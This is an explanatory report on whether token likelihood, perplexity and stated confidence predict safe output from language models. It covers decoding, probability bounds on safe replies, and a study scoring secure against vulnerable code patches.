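# Whether model confidence and likelihood predict safe output generation in language models

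## What do likelihood, perplexity and confidence measure?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots and coding assistants write by repeatedly using these probabilities to pick the next piece. Anyone with access to them can also compute the probability the model assigns to an existing text, such as a refusal or a secure version of a function, without generating any text.

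A model can give safe answers a high probability and still write unsafe ones, and a model that is sure of its own code doesn't necessarily leave fewer security holes in it. To see where these predictions fail, we need to know exactly what each number measures. That is hard because the literature calls at least three different measurements "confidence".

### How a model writes

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words, one at a time. At each step, the model produces a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a simplified vocabulary of four words. "All" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

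A decoding method then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one, here "all", so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "that" comes up about once in twelve draws. Either way, the chosen token joins the context and the model computes new probabilities for the next position, so an unlikely token drawn early can change all the text after it.

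Most systems sample with a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy decoding. A temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. The formulas below use the probabilities at temperature 1, so a score computed from them describes a model sampled at temperature 1. A product that runs the same network at 0.2 has a different distribution of outputs.

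### Scoring a text the model did not write

To score a given text, an evaluator feeds it to the model and records the probability the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Each prediction is based on the text's actual tokens, so if the model favoured "Sure" but the text has "I", the next prediction follows "I". This method is called teacher forcing, a term from training, where the model likewise always gets the correct history instead of its own guesses.

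Take the three-token text "I can't help" as a reply to some request, with invented probabilities.

| Given token | Its probability | Alternatives at that position | Log of its probability | Entropy at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.5 | Sure 0.25, Sorry 0.25 | −0.693 | 1.040 |
| can't | 0.25 | can 0.75 | −1.386 | 0.562 |
| help | 0.8 | say 0.2 | −0.223 | 0.500 |

The probability of the whole text is the product 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood:

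$$\log P(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it and $N$ is the number of tokens. The example gives −0.693 − 1.386 − 0.223 = −2.303 (up to rounding), the natural logarithm of 0.1.

Perplexity averages over the tokens, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

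The perplexity is exp(2.303 / 3), or about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means that the text was more predictable to the model. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025) gives two limiting cases, in which a model that assigns probability 1 to every token in the text has a perplexity of 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size.

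Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at a position, whichever token then follows:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy averages 0.70 across the three positions, and researchers read a low value as confidence. If the text had "can" instead of "can't", the log-likelihood would rise, because "can" is three times as probable, but the entropy at that position would still be 0.562. Entropy measures how strongly the model favors some tokens over others, regardless of which token appears in the text.

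Length affects log-likelihood and perplexity differently. Adding a fourth token, "you", with a probability of 0.9 lowers the log-likelihood to −2.408, because each further token multiplies the text's probability by a number below one. But it improves the perplexity to 1.83, because the new token was easier to predict than the average of the others. The two measures can therefore rank a short unsafe text and a longer safe one in opposite orders.

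These measures can also make the same difference look large or small. *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?* (Melo, Reis and colleagues, 2026) scored two versions of a passage from NumPy, a Python library, with the open model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The vulnerable version checked the bounds of an array too late, and the fixed version checked them earlier. Perplexity was nearly equal, at 4.98 for the vulnerable version and 5.11 for the fixed one. The log-likelihoods were −300.22 and −305.13, and that gap of 4.91 makes the vulnerable text roughly 135 times as probable. Length does not explain the gap, because the figures imply about 187 tokens for each version. Entropy was 1.36 for the vulnerable version and 1.30 for the fixed one, so by that measure the model was slightly more confident on the fixed version.

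Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer. It depends on how much context each token gets, too. In Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, GPT-2 large has a perplexity of 19.44 on a test set split into separate blocks and 16.44 when the blocks overlap, which gives tokens more context.

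### Three things called confidence

"Confidence" can refer to a model's score for a given text. Kotti and colleagues computed the perplexity of 18 models on 2,254 code files from GitHub and described the result as the models' confidence. This measures how predictable existing code is to each model. They also suggest that a development team could review highly confident suggestions more lightly, but that advice concerns code the model has just written, which is different from the code they measured.

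For that object the usual measure is generation uncertainty. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, a study of security flaws in generated code, take the log-likelihood of the program $y$ that the model wrote in answer to a prompt $q$, divide it by the number of tokens $N$ and flip the sign:

$$U(y) = -\frac{\log P(y \mid q)}{N}$$

Generation uncertainty is calculated like perplexity, but without the final exponential. If the model had generated "I can't help", its generation uncertainty would be 2.303 / 3, or 0.77. The two measures differ in where the text comes from. Decoding favors tokens the model rates likely, so the model's own output consists mostly of such tokens and usually has low uncertainty, whether the text is good or bad. A given text was not selected this way and may contain tokens the model would almost never generate.

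Verbalized confidence is a number the model generates when prompted to rate its own confidence. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had a model write a program, then prompted it in a separate call for the probability that the program was secure, assuming it passed its functional tests. Because the answer is itself generated text, a model can output "0.95" for a program whose tokens had low probability, or "0.4" for one it generated with very low entropy.

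*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a language model assigns probabilities to text by construction, while its stated confidence has to be elicited, and that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Researchers haven't settled which is the better guide to correctness. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that reached opposite conclusions, and finds that the result can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

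### Level and ranking

One way a confidence score can be wrong is by being too high or too low. A model that reports 90% confidence should be right nine times in ten. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed success rate, and the usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort outputs into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of outputs in it. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of a model that always reports 100% confidence and is right 20% of the time, which has an error of 0.8.

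The score can also fail to rank good outputs above bad ones. The standard measure of this ranking is AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance.

Suppose a model writes four programs, two secure and two insecure. Its stated confidence is 0.99 and 0.97 for the secure programs, and 0.93 and 0.91 for the insecure ones. All four fall in the same bin, with an average confidence of 0.95 and a success rate of 0.5, so the calibration error is very high, at 0.45. Yet the AUROC is 1 because both secure programs rank above both insecure ones, and a developer who kept only programs above 0.95 would make no mistakes. If the stated confidence were instead 0.5 for all four, the calibration error would be zero, but the score would be useless for choosing among them. *On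 the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out this possibility.

Confidence levels are easily corrected by rescaling if someone has labelled outputs to fit the correction on, but rescaling does not change how the outputs are ranked. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that rescaling cut the calibration error of four models' verbalized confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to between 0.005 and 0.032. It could not improve the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong, which was only 0.53 to 0.60. Good calibration therefore does not show that a model's confidence can pick out unsafe outputs. Log-likelihood and perplexity are not estimates of a success rate, so ranking is the natural test for them.

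### What counts as safe

None of these numbers refers to safety. An evaluator has to bring in a separate test, and the tests differ by field.

The strictest studies of generated code run the program. Rahman and colleagues call a program secure and working if it passes every functional test and every security test. One of their examples of failure is a function that returns the expected value and passes its unit test but is insecure because it hashes a password without a salt, the random data added to make stolen hashes harder to crack. Siddiq and colleagues also require code to work and to withstand a set of exploits. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) also uses targeted security tests. In these studies, "secure" means free of the flaws tested for.

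Some studies of conversation count a reply as safe if it refuses a harmful request. Others use a second model to judge the reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that grades replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts grades of 0.75 or higher as harmful. A reply graded 0.5 therefore counts as not harmful, though it may not be a refusal.

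Once the safety test is fixed, every possible reply to a prompt either passes or fails. The probability of a safe output is the total probability of all the replies that pass, so the score of any single text does not measure it.

### Why evaluators use scores anyway

The most obvious reason to score existing text is that it takes less computation than generating new text. A model writing 500 tokens has to run once for each, because every token depends on the ones before it. When the text already exists, a single pass gives the probabilities at all positions. Rahman and colleagues scored finished programs under two sets of instructions, with two passes per program, and got through 1,000 programs in 20 to 35 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Using a frontier model as a judge cost them $7.30 per 1,000 programs, so the saving over a judge is small. The saving over security tests is much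 larger, because someone who already knows the vulnerability has to write a test for every task. But scoring a given safe text also takes human work, because someone has to supply the text.

First-token evaluation takes even less compute. The evaluator asks the model a question with fixed answers and compares the probabilities of the possible first tokens, such as "Yes" and "No", without having the model generate any text.

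Kotti and colleagues add that such scores need no domain knowledge and work for any model and task, whereas tests of output can be unreliable and take a lot of work to build. This is a reasonable argument for using perplexity as a general measure, but it does not show that perplexity tracks security.

Scoring a particular harmful text is also useful for studying rare events, because one pass through the model returns the text's probability, however small. Sampling can easily miss such events. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, ten samples will miss it 999 times out of 1,000, and the evaluator will record the model as safe. A deployed model generates far more than ten outputs, so rare harms can still occur regularly. Angell and colleagues calculate that a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query, at a million queries a day, produces one harmful output a day on average.

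All of this requires access to token probabilities, and outsiders have little or no such access for many of the most widely used models. Melo and colleagues studied only open models because closed ones usually let users generate text but not see the probability of every token. On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* includes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support token probabilities, and a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained token probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only with reasoning switched off and without a fixed output format. Even with an open model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, Siddiq and colleagues had to use stated confidence and repeated sampling instead because their hosting service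 did not provide token probabilities.

An interface that returns probabilities may return them only for tokens the model has just written. Evaluators can use these to measure generation uncertainty, but not to score a safe text of their own choosing, so studies that score chosen texts rely heavily on open models that researchers can run themselves.

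## When does a high score on a safe text imply that the model will write it?

A high score on one safe text supports a firm prediction in two cases. If every token in the text is the model's most likely token at its position, greedy decoding writes that text. If the whole text has a probability above one half, greedy decoding writes it and sampling gives safe output more often than not. Texts of realistic length usually have probabilities far below one half, and a safe text can then be the model's most likely output even though sampling produces unsafe text most of the time.

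### The score of one text is a lower bound

A prompt usually has many safe replies. A model can refuse a request in thousands of wordings, and two secure functions may differ only in their variable names. What matters is the total probability of all of them. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe a tool that computes bounds on this total, which they define as a sum over complete texts:

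$$P(\text{safe} \mid q) = \sum_{x} P(x \mid q)\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ is safe}]$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, and $x$ runs over every text the model could write, including its end marker. The last factor is 1 if the text passes the safety test and 0 if it fails. No term is negative, so the probability of any one safe text is a lower bound on the total. If a safe refusal has a probability of 0.3, the model writes a safe text between 30% and 100% of the time.

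Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the safe replies of ordinary length. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, represent the possible outputs as a tree in which each branch is a token and each leaf is a complete text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a tree of 32-token replies has more than $10^{165}$ leaves. Exploring part of the tree still gives valid bounds on the total probability of a safe reply. The combined probability of the safe leaves found so far is a lower bound, and one minus the combined probability of the unsafe leaves found so far is an upper bound.

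Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that is asked to list files and answers with a shell command. Its most probable complete answer, `ls -la`, has a probability of 0.30. Two other harmless commands have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.10, and a command that deletes the home directory has 0.09. The probability of a safe output is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. An evaluator who scored only `ls -la` would know only that the probability of a safe output is at least 0.30.

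In real refusals, the probability can be spread much more thinly across phrasings. In one experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues had two open reasoning models each write 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts that push a model towards toxic text. For every chain, they searched the possible answers and tried to certify that at least 90% of the probability was on safe ones. Among chains that ended in a decision to refuse, they succeeded for 45 of 103 from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 1 of 301 from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. They certified that less than 90% was on safe answers for only 6 and 9 of those chains, respectively. Most cases stayed unresolved because the refusals had so many phrasings that the probability of each fell below the search's cutoff of one in a thousand. A low score on a particular refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will comply.

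*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in question answering, where "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one answer, so the most probable string may not express the most probable meaning.

### When the most likely text is safe and the model is not

Suppose the first token of a model's answer to some prompt can only be A or B. B leads to a single safe text, while A leads to three equally likely unsafe texts.

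| First token | Continuation | Probability of the whole text | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (0.4) | only one | 0.4 | yes |
| A (0.6) | first of three | 0.2 | no |
| A (0.6) | second of three | 0.2 | no |
| A (0.6) | third of three | 0.2 | no |

The safe text is twice as probable as any other. Greedy decoding nevertheless starts with A, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and everything after A is unsafe. Sampling at temperature 1 starts with A 60% of the time. Lower temperatures make matters worse:

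| Decoding method | Chance of an unsafe text |
|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 60% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 69% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.2 | 88% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% |
| Choosing the most probable whole text | 0% |

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses a similar example to show that lowering the temperature favors, at each step, the token whose possible continuations have the most total probability, even if that total is split among many texts. A common misconception is that it favors the most probable whole texts. That would require raising each whole text's probability to a power and rescaling. Squaring the whole-text probabilities gives the safe text 0.16 and the three unsafe ones 0.04 each, so after rescaling the model would be safe 57% of the time. At temperature 0.5, which squares the probabilities token by token, it is safe 31% of the time.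 The guarantees that Wadhwa and colleagues compute hold only at temperature 1.

The opposite mismatch, where greedy decoding is safe and sampling is not, can occur with ordinary probabilities. Suppose a program has 20 memory accesses, and the model independently includes the necessary bounds check at each with 90% probability. The most likely program has all 20 checks, and greedy decoding writes it. Its probability is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, so about 88% of sampled programs lack at least one check. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) makes the general point that the most likely text is often not among the texts one would expect from sampling.

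### Long texts, sums and averages

A text of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a total probability of $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Even though every token is highly predictable, the model will write a different text about 87% of the time, though that text may be just as safe.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how quickly the number of possible replies grows with length. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, which they interpret as the effective number of plausible next tokens. Training a model to follow instructions and human preferences reduces it sharply, in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. Even if the factor stayed at 1.2, a 100-token reply would have $1.2^{100}$, or about 83 million, effective versions, and a typical one would have a probability of around one in 83 million.

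Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over tokens, so it can be low even when one essential token is unlikely. For example, a secure function might have 200 tokens, of which 199 have a probability of 0.999 and one, the name of the safe library call, has a probability of 0.01. Its perplexity would be 1.02, close to the minimum of 1, but the model would write it less than 1% of the time.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, must give high scores to some texts they won't write. The proof concerns copying strings of zeros and ones. If a model copies some arbitrarily long string with complete certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its average log-probability loss on them approaches zero as they grow. Changing one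 symbol in a very long input barely changes the model's predictions, so the model continues as if the symbol had not changed. Dividing by the length then makes the loss from that one error negligible. Tests with a small transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B compared a string of zeros with one that ended in a single 1. As the strings grew, their scores converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply.

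### Beating one unsafe text

Many evaluations compare a model's scores for a safe text and an unsafe one, and count how often the safe text scores higher. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, call this a forced choice because the model has only two options in the test but an enormous number when it writes. In the A/B example, the safe text is twice as likely as each of the three unsafe texts but less likely than the three combined.

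A rule from multiple-choice testing shows when comparing the probabilities of two texts is enough to establish which answer a model is more likely to give. The probability left for all other strings must be smaller than the gap between the two leading options. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give the example of a question about what to use to submerge oneself in water. "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if every one of those strings meant "puddle", its total would be 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still rank first.

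Applied to a safe text with probability $s$ and an unsafe text with probability $u$, the condition is

$$1 - s - u < s - u \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the other outputs could all be unsafe, the guaranteed probability of a safe output is only the safe text's own probability, no matter how far it outscores a particular unsafe text. The two versions of the NumPy passage in the previous section had log-likelihoods of about −300 and −305, so almost all the probability lay on other texts. The model could therefore write vulnerable code at nearly any rate, even though one version was 135 times as likely as the other.

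### The safe beginning that the evaluator supplies

Teacher forcing scores each token as if the model had already written everything before it. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" 98% of the time and "I" 2% of the time, and a 20-token refusal starts with "I". Given that word, each of the remaining 19 tokens has a probability of 0.99. The refusal has a low perplexity of 1.23 because 19 of its 20 tokens are scored after an "I" that the model rarely writes by itself. The model generates the full refusal only 1.7% of the time.

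*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies this problem for harmful text. It compares three ways to measure the probability that a query will elicit instructions for making a dangerous substance. The first is the probability of a fixed sentence containing the instructions, which takes a single pass but may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions in any wording. The second is the probability of the key word alone, given the part of the sentence before it. This gives higher figures, but it describes an attack only if the attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply. The third is repeated sampling, which comes closest to measuring the intended probability but takes the most compute.

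Training may make the gap wider. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) summarizes an argument by Bachmann and Nagarajan that a model trained with teacher forcing can learn to predict the easy later tokens from the part of the answer it has already received. The hard decision at the start then gets too little training signal, so the model gets it wrong when writing alone, and the errors build up. Researchers have disagreed about how much this affects generated text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) cites studies on both sides and reports that models trained with teacher forcing do accumulate errors.

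### Answers that follow reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning $c$ before its answer $y$, so the probability of an answer is an average over all the chains it might write:

$$P(y \mid q) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid q)\,P(y \mid q, c)$$

Scoring a safe answer directly after the prompt measures how likely the model is to give that answer without a chain of thought, but in use the model may almost never answer without one. Scoring the answer after one sampled chain of thought is better, but the score applies only to that chain.

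The choice of chain can reverse the result. In the experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues, the DeepSeek model was certifiably at least 90% safe after some chains and certifiably below 90% after others on 7 of the 10 toxicity prompts and 9 of the 10 prompts that invited insecure code. The Qwen model showed this split on 5 of the 10 code prompts and on none of the toxicity prompts, where only one of its 500 chains led to an answer that the researchers could certify as safe.

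Even safe code in a model's reasoning chain does not reliably predict a safe answer. Of the Qwen model's chains whose draft code passed the security check, 49% led to an answer that was certifiably below 90% safe. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft stopped just before the line where the vulnerability would appear, and the answer included the vulnerability.

### When the inference holds

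Suppose a safe text, including its end marker, has a probability above one half. A model sampled at temperature 1 will write that text more than half the time, so the model's output will be safe more than half the time.

If the model gives a safe text $x$ a probability above one half, greedy decoding writes $x$ every time. The probability of $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. None of these exceeds 1, so none can be smaller than the product, and each token therefore has a probability above one half. Its competitors together have less than one half, so it is the top choice. Greedy decoding picks the first token of $x$, then chooses the second in the same context in which the evaluator scored it, and continues this way to the end.

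The result also covers sampling at any temperature $T$ below 1. Lowering the temperature raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, and this can't reduce the share of the top token, whose probability is $p_1$:

$$\frac{p_1^{1/T}}{\sum_v p_v^{1/T}} \;\ge\; \frac{p_1^{1/T}}{p_1^{1/T-1}\sum_v p_v} = p_1$$

The inequality holds because no $p_v$ exceeds $p_1$. Every token of $x$ is a top choice, so $x$ becomes at least as probable as before. Above temperature 1, $x$ can become less probable.

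One half is the lowest threshold that works. If B had a probability of 0.49 and A 0.51 in the earlier example, greedy decoding would still always be unsafe. A text of $N$ tokens passes the threshold when its perplexity is below $2^{1/N}$, which is 1.035 for 20 tokens and 1.0035 for 200. An inequality that Veličković and colleagues use shows that if every token has a probability of at least $1 - \gamma$, the chance of departing from the text anywhere is at most $N\gamma$. For 200 tokens, a probability of 99.75% at every position is therefore enough.

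Greedy decoding writes a text, whatever its total probability, if and only if each token is the model's top choice after the ones before it, with ties broken in its favor. An evaluator can check this in one scoring pass by recording each token's rank. Teacher forcing does not distort the result, because when every token is the top choice, the supplied history is also the history the model would have written. A 20-token text can pass with a probability of 0.3 at each position if every competitor is lower, even though its total probability is about 3 in 100 billion. A text with near-perfect perplexity fails if one token ranks second. Failure does not prove that the model's output is unsafe, since the model may have switched to a synonym and written another safe text.

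A harmless greedy reply does not show that sampling is safe. Angell and colleagues found harmful outputs among repeated samples for many queries that had such a reply. To assess sampling, an evaluator can add up the probabilities of several different safe texts. A sum above one half shows that sampling at temperature 1 is safe more often than not, but it does not show that greedy decoding is safe. For example, if one first token has a probability of 0.4 and leads to unsafe text, and two others have 0.3 each and lead to safe text, sampling is safe 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always picks the token that leads to unsafe text.

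Being safe more than half the time is also a very low standard, and certifying a higher one takes a lot of computation. For code completions of at most 32 tokens from Qwen3-4B, Wadhwa and colleagues needed about 1,160 runs of the model per prompt to resolve every completion with a probability above one in a thousand. On average, 25% of the probability remained unresolved. Lowering the threshold to one in ten thousand took about 6,100 runs and left 15% unresolved.

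Evidence that a model is unsafe can take less computation to find than evidence that it is safe. Nazeri and colleagues define harm as something later text cannot undo, so the full probability of an unsafe beginning counts toward the probability of an unsafe output. In the shell-command example, treating the deletion command `rm` and the permission command `chmod` as violations as soon as they appear lowers the upper bound on the probability of a safe output from 0.91 to 0.83, with three fewer runs of the model. The probability of a safe beginning can't be counted toward safety in the same way, because the rest of the text can still turn unsafe.

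## Do code models assign higher probability to secure code than to vulnerable code?

It depends on whether probability is measured per token or over the whole passage. In a comparison of 2,516 pairs of secure and vulnerable passages, six open code models assigned the secure version a higher probability per token about three quarters of the time, but assigned the vulnerable version a higher total probability about 84% of the time. The results differ because security fixes usually make code longer, which lowers its total probability. The models didn't generate any code in this comparison, so it doesn't measure how often they write the vulnerable version.

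### Correct code is usually more predictable

Researchers had good reason to expect models to assign high probability to secure code. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) showed in *On the Naturalness of Software* that code is more repetitive than English. They used n-gram models, which predict each token from the few tokens before it, based on how often such sequences occur in a training corpus. With enough context, the average negative log-probability of a token in English text fell to just under 8 bits (a perplexity of about 256). It was much lower for ten Java projects, in some cases below 2 bits (a perplexity of 4). Java's simple syntax only partly explains this, because the models predicted code from the project they were trained on better than code from other Java projects.

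Because programmers repeat themselves so much, an unusual line may be a mistake. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn et al., 2015) tested this on 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects, using entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, to measure how unpredictable each line was. Buggy lines had higher entropy than other lines. When a fix deleted at most five lines from a file, the replacements had on average 1.19 to 1.26 bits per token less entropy than the lines they replaced. In the networking library Netty, for example, a mistaken call to `setSuccess` had an entropy of 5.96 bits per token. The correct call, `trySuccess`, had an entropy of 1.34 because the same file already used it three times.

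There were many exceptions. One programmer had copied a line and forgotten to change a variable name, so the buggy line looked familiar and the fix was 5.75 bits per token less predictable. When Ray and colleagues ranked lines by the raw score and inspected the top 5%, they did only 17% better at finding bugs than with a random order.

Their result is also an average per token, and the fixes replaced 88,058 buggy lines with 204,242 fixed ones. One bug in the search library Lucene was a call to `directory.mkdir()` without checking that the directory had been created. The fix wrapped the call in a check and raised an error on failure, which lowered the average from 9.21 to 5.34 bits per token. But the original statement has 6 tokens and the fix has at least 16, so the total rose from roughly 55 bits to at least 85, making the fix much less probable as a whole.

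Kotti and colleagues ranked 14 programming languages by perplexity for each of 18 models. Shell had the highest perplexity in every model, and Java was always among the three lowest. Languages they classed as strongly typed, such as Java, Go and C#, tended to have lower perplexity than scripting languages, although C ranked below several scripting languages. The rankings were similar across models, with a median correlation of 0.95 between pairs of models, but the absolute perplexity values differed. Comments raised perplexity by less than 1% in the median file.

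These differences between languages and models have nothing to do with whether the code is safe. A C file may have a higher perplexity than a Java file just because it is in C. A fair test has to compare secure and vulnerable versions of the same code under the same model.

### Vulnerable code and its patch

Melo and colleagues ran such a test, starting from 11,205 records of security fixes in public software projects. They kept records in which a single commit (a recorded change) to a single file fixed the vulnerability. Each record also needed a severity rating and a type from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. They then dropped types with fewer than 30 examples, which left 25 types. The most common were cross-site scripting, with 390 pairs, and two kinds of memory error, with 229 and 221.

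The paper gives the number of pairs as both 2,422 and 2,516. There are 2,422 distinct vulnerabilities, but some appear more than once, partly because the researchers made a separate entry for each weakness type when a fix had several. The released dataset, *DeltaSecommits* (Melo, Reis and colleagues, 2026), has 2,516 rows, and the paper's percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 2,516. Removing the duplicates changed the results by at most 0.1 percentage points.

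The six models had between 3 and 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. All were base models, trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. The researchers scored the changed lines and some surrounding lines, both before and after the patch. The table shows how often each measure favored the secure version.

| Model | Lower perplexity | Lower entropy | Higher log-likelihood | All three |
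|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 75.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 8.9% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 16.3% | 9.2% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 74.6% | 76.4% | 15.5% | 8.2% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 74.4% | 76.2% | 16.1% | 8.5% |
| Mellum-4B | 72.5% | 72.4% | 15.3% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 75.9% | 75.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |

The perplexity column matches what Ray and colleagues found for ordinary bugs, but the log-likelihood column shows the opposite. The results hardly vary between models.

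Melo and colleagues' main finding is that the models show a bias toward insecure code in about 92% of cases. They counted a pair as misaligned if any one of the three measures favored the vulnerable version, which is an easy condition to meet. If each measure were an independent coin flip, 87.5% of pairs would count as misaligned. Perplexity and entropy are correlated in this data, so the true figure for a model with no bias would be lower, but it would still be at least half. All three measures favored the vulnerable version in only about 14% of pairs. If a pair instead counted as aligned when any measure favored the secure version, the same data would show a bias toward secure code in about 86% of cases.

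The paper acknowledges that its definition is inclusive and that the 92% figure results mainly from log-likelihood. In about 60% of pairs, the secure version had lower perplexity and lower entropy but also lower log-likelihood. Whether the models favor vulnerable code therefore depends on whether log-likelihood is the right measure for these pairs.

### Patches add tokens

Log-likelihood falls with every added token, and the patched passages were longer on average, by 71 tokens for the StarCoder2 models and up to 136 for Mellum. At a perplexity of 5, each token lowers the log-likelihood by ln 5, or 1.61, so 71 extra tokens lower it by 114 and 136 extra tokens lower it by 219. By comparison, the gap in the NumPy example, where the two versions are equally long, is 4.91.

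The definitions show exactly how much of the disagreement between the measures is due to length. For a text $x$ with $N$ tokens,

$$\log P(x) = -N \,\ln \text{PPL}(x)$$

If two texts have the same length, the one with lower perplexity has the higher log-likelihood. The secure version can have both lower perplexity and lower log-likelihood only if it is longer. So in at least 60% of the pairs, the secure version was longer and would have had the higher log-likelihood if it had kept its perplexity but matched the vulnerable version's length.

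Any sufficiently predictable addition produces this pattern, whether it is a bounds check or a routine logging statement. Suppose a 100-token passage has a perplexity of 5, and a change adds 71 tokens, each with a probability of one half. Perplexity improves to 3.4, but log-likelihood falls by 49. Longer passages also give the model more context and dilute the first few tokens, which are hard to predict, so the perplexity result is weaker evidence than it looks that models assign higher probability to secure code. Scoring ordinary changes that add the same amount of code without fixing a vulnerability would be a useful control.

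The size of the gaps fits the same explanation. Melo and colleagues report a preference loss, which for large gaps nearly equals the vulnerable version's log-likelihood minus the patched version's. Mellum had the highest average loss on each of the 12 most common weakness types, and patches also added the most tokens for that model. Melo and colleagues say that memory errors had the highest losses and that injection flaws, where an attacker slips commands into a program's input, had lower ones. CodeLlama-13B's results only partly match this pattern. Among memory errors, its average loss was 70.8 for out-of-bounds writes but only 45.2 for out-of-bounds reads, which is lower than the 67.9 for SQL injection.

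Melo and colleagues argue that length does not explain their result. For CodeLlama-7B, they found a correlation of only −0.078 between the number of tokens a patch added and whether the secure version had the higher log-likelihood. They also found no significant effect of length in a logistic regression (p = 0.595), and they report similarly negligible results for the other models.

This control doesn't answer the objection. It tests whether outcomes differ between pairs with large and small differences in length, but the objection is about what would happen if the lengths were equal. The correlation can also be tiny even when length fully determines which version has the higher log-likelihood. Suppose that in 100 pairs, 83 patches add 20 tokens, one adds 5,000 and 16 remove 10, and that the shorter version always has the higher log-likelihood. The correlation is only −0.07, because the 5,000-token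 patch accounts for almost all the variation in length difference.

A regression could detect a split that clean, but the two reported statistics, a correlation of −0.078 and a p-value of 0.595, are hard to reconcile. Over 2,516 pairs, that correlation would normally have a p-value of about 0.0001. A p-value of 0.595 would fit a sample of roughly 50 pairs. A better control would compare only pairs whose two versions are the same length, or use all the pairs to estimate the log-likelihood gap at equal length.

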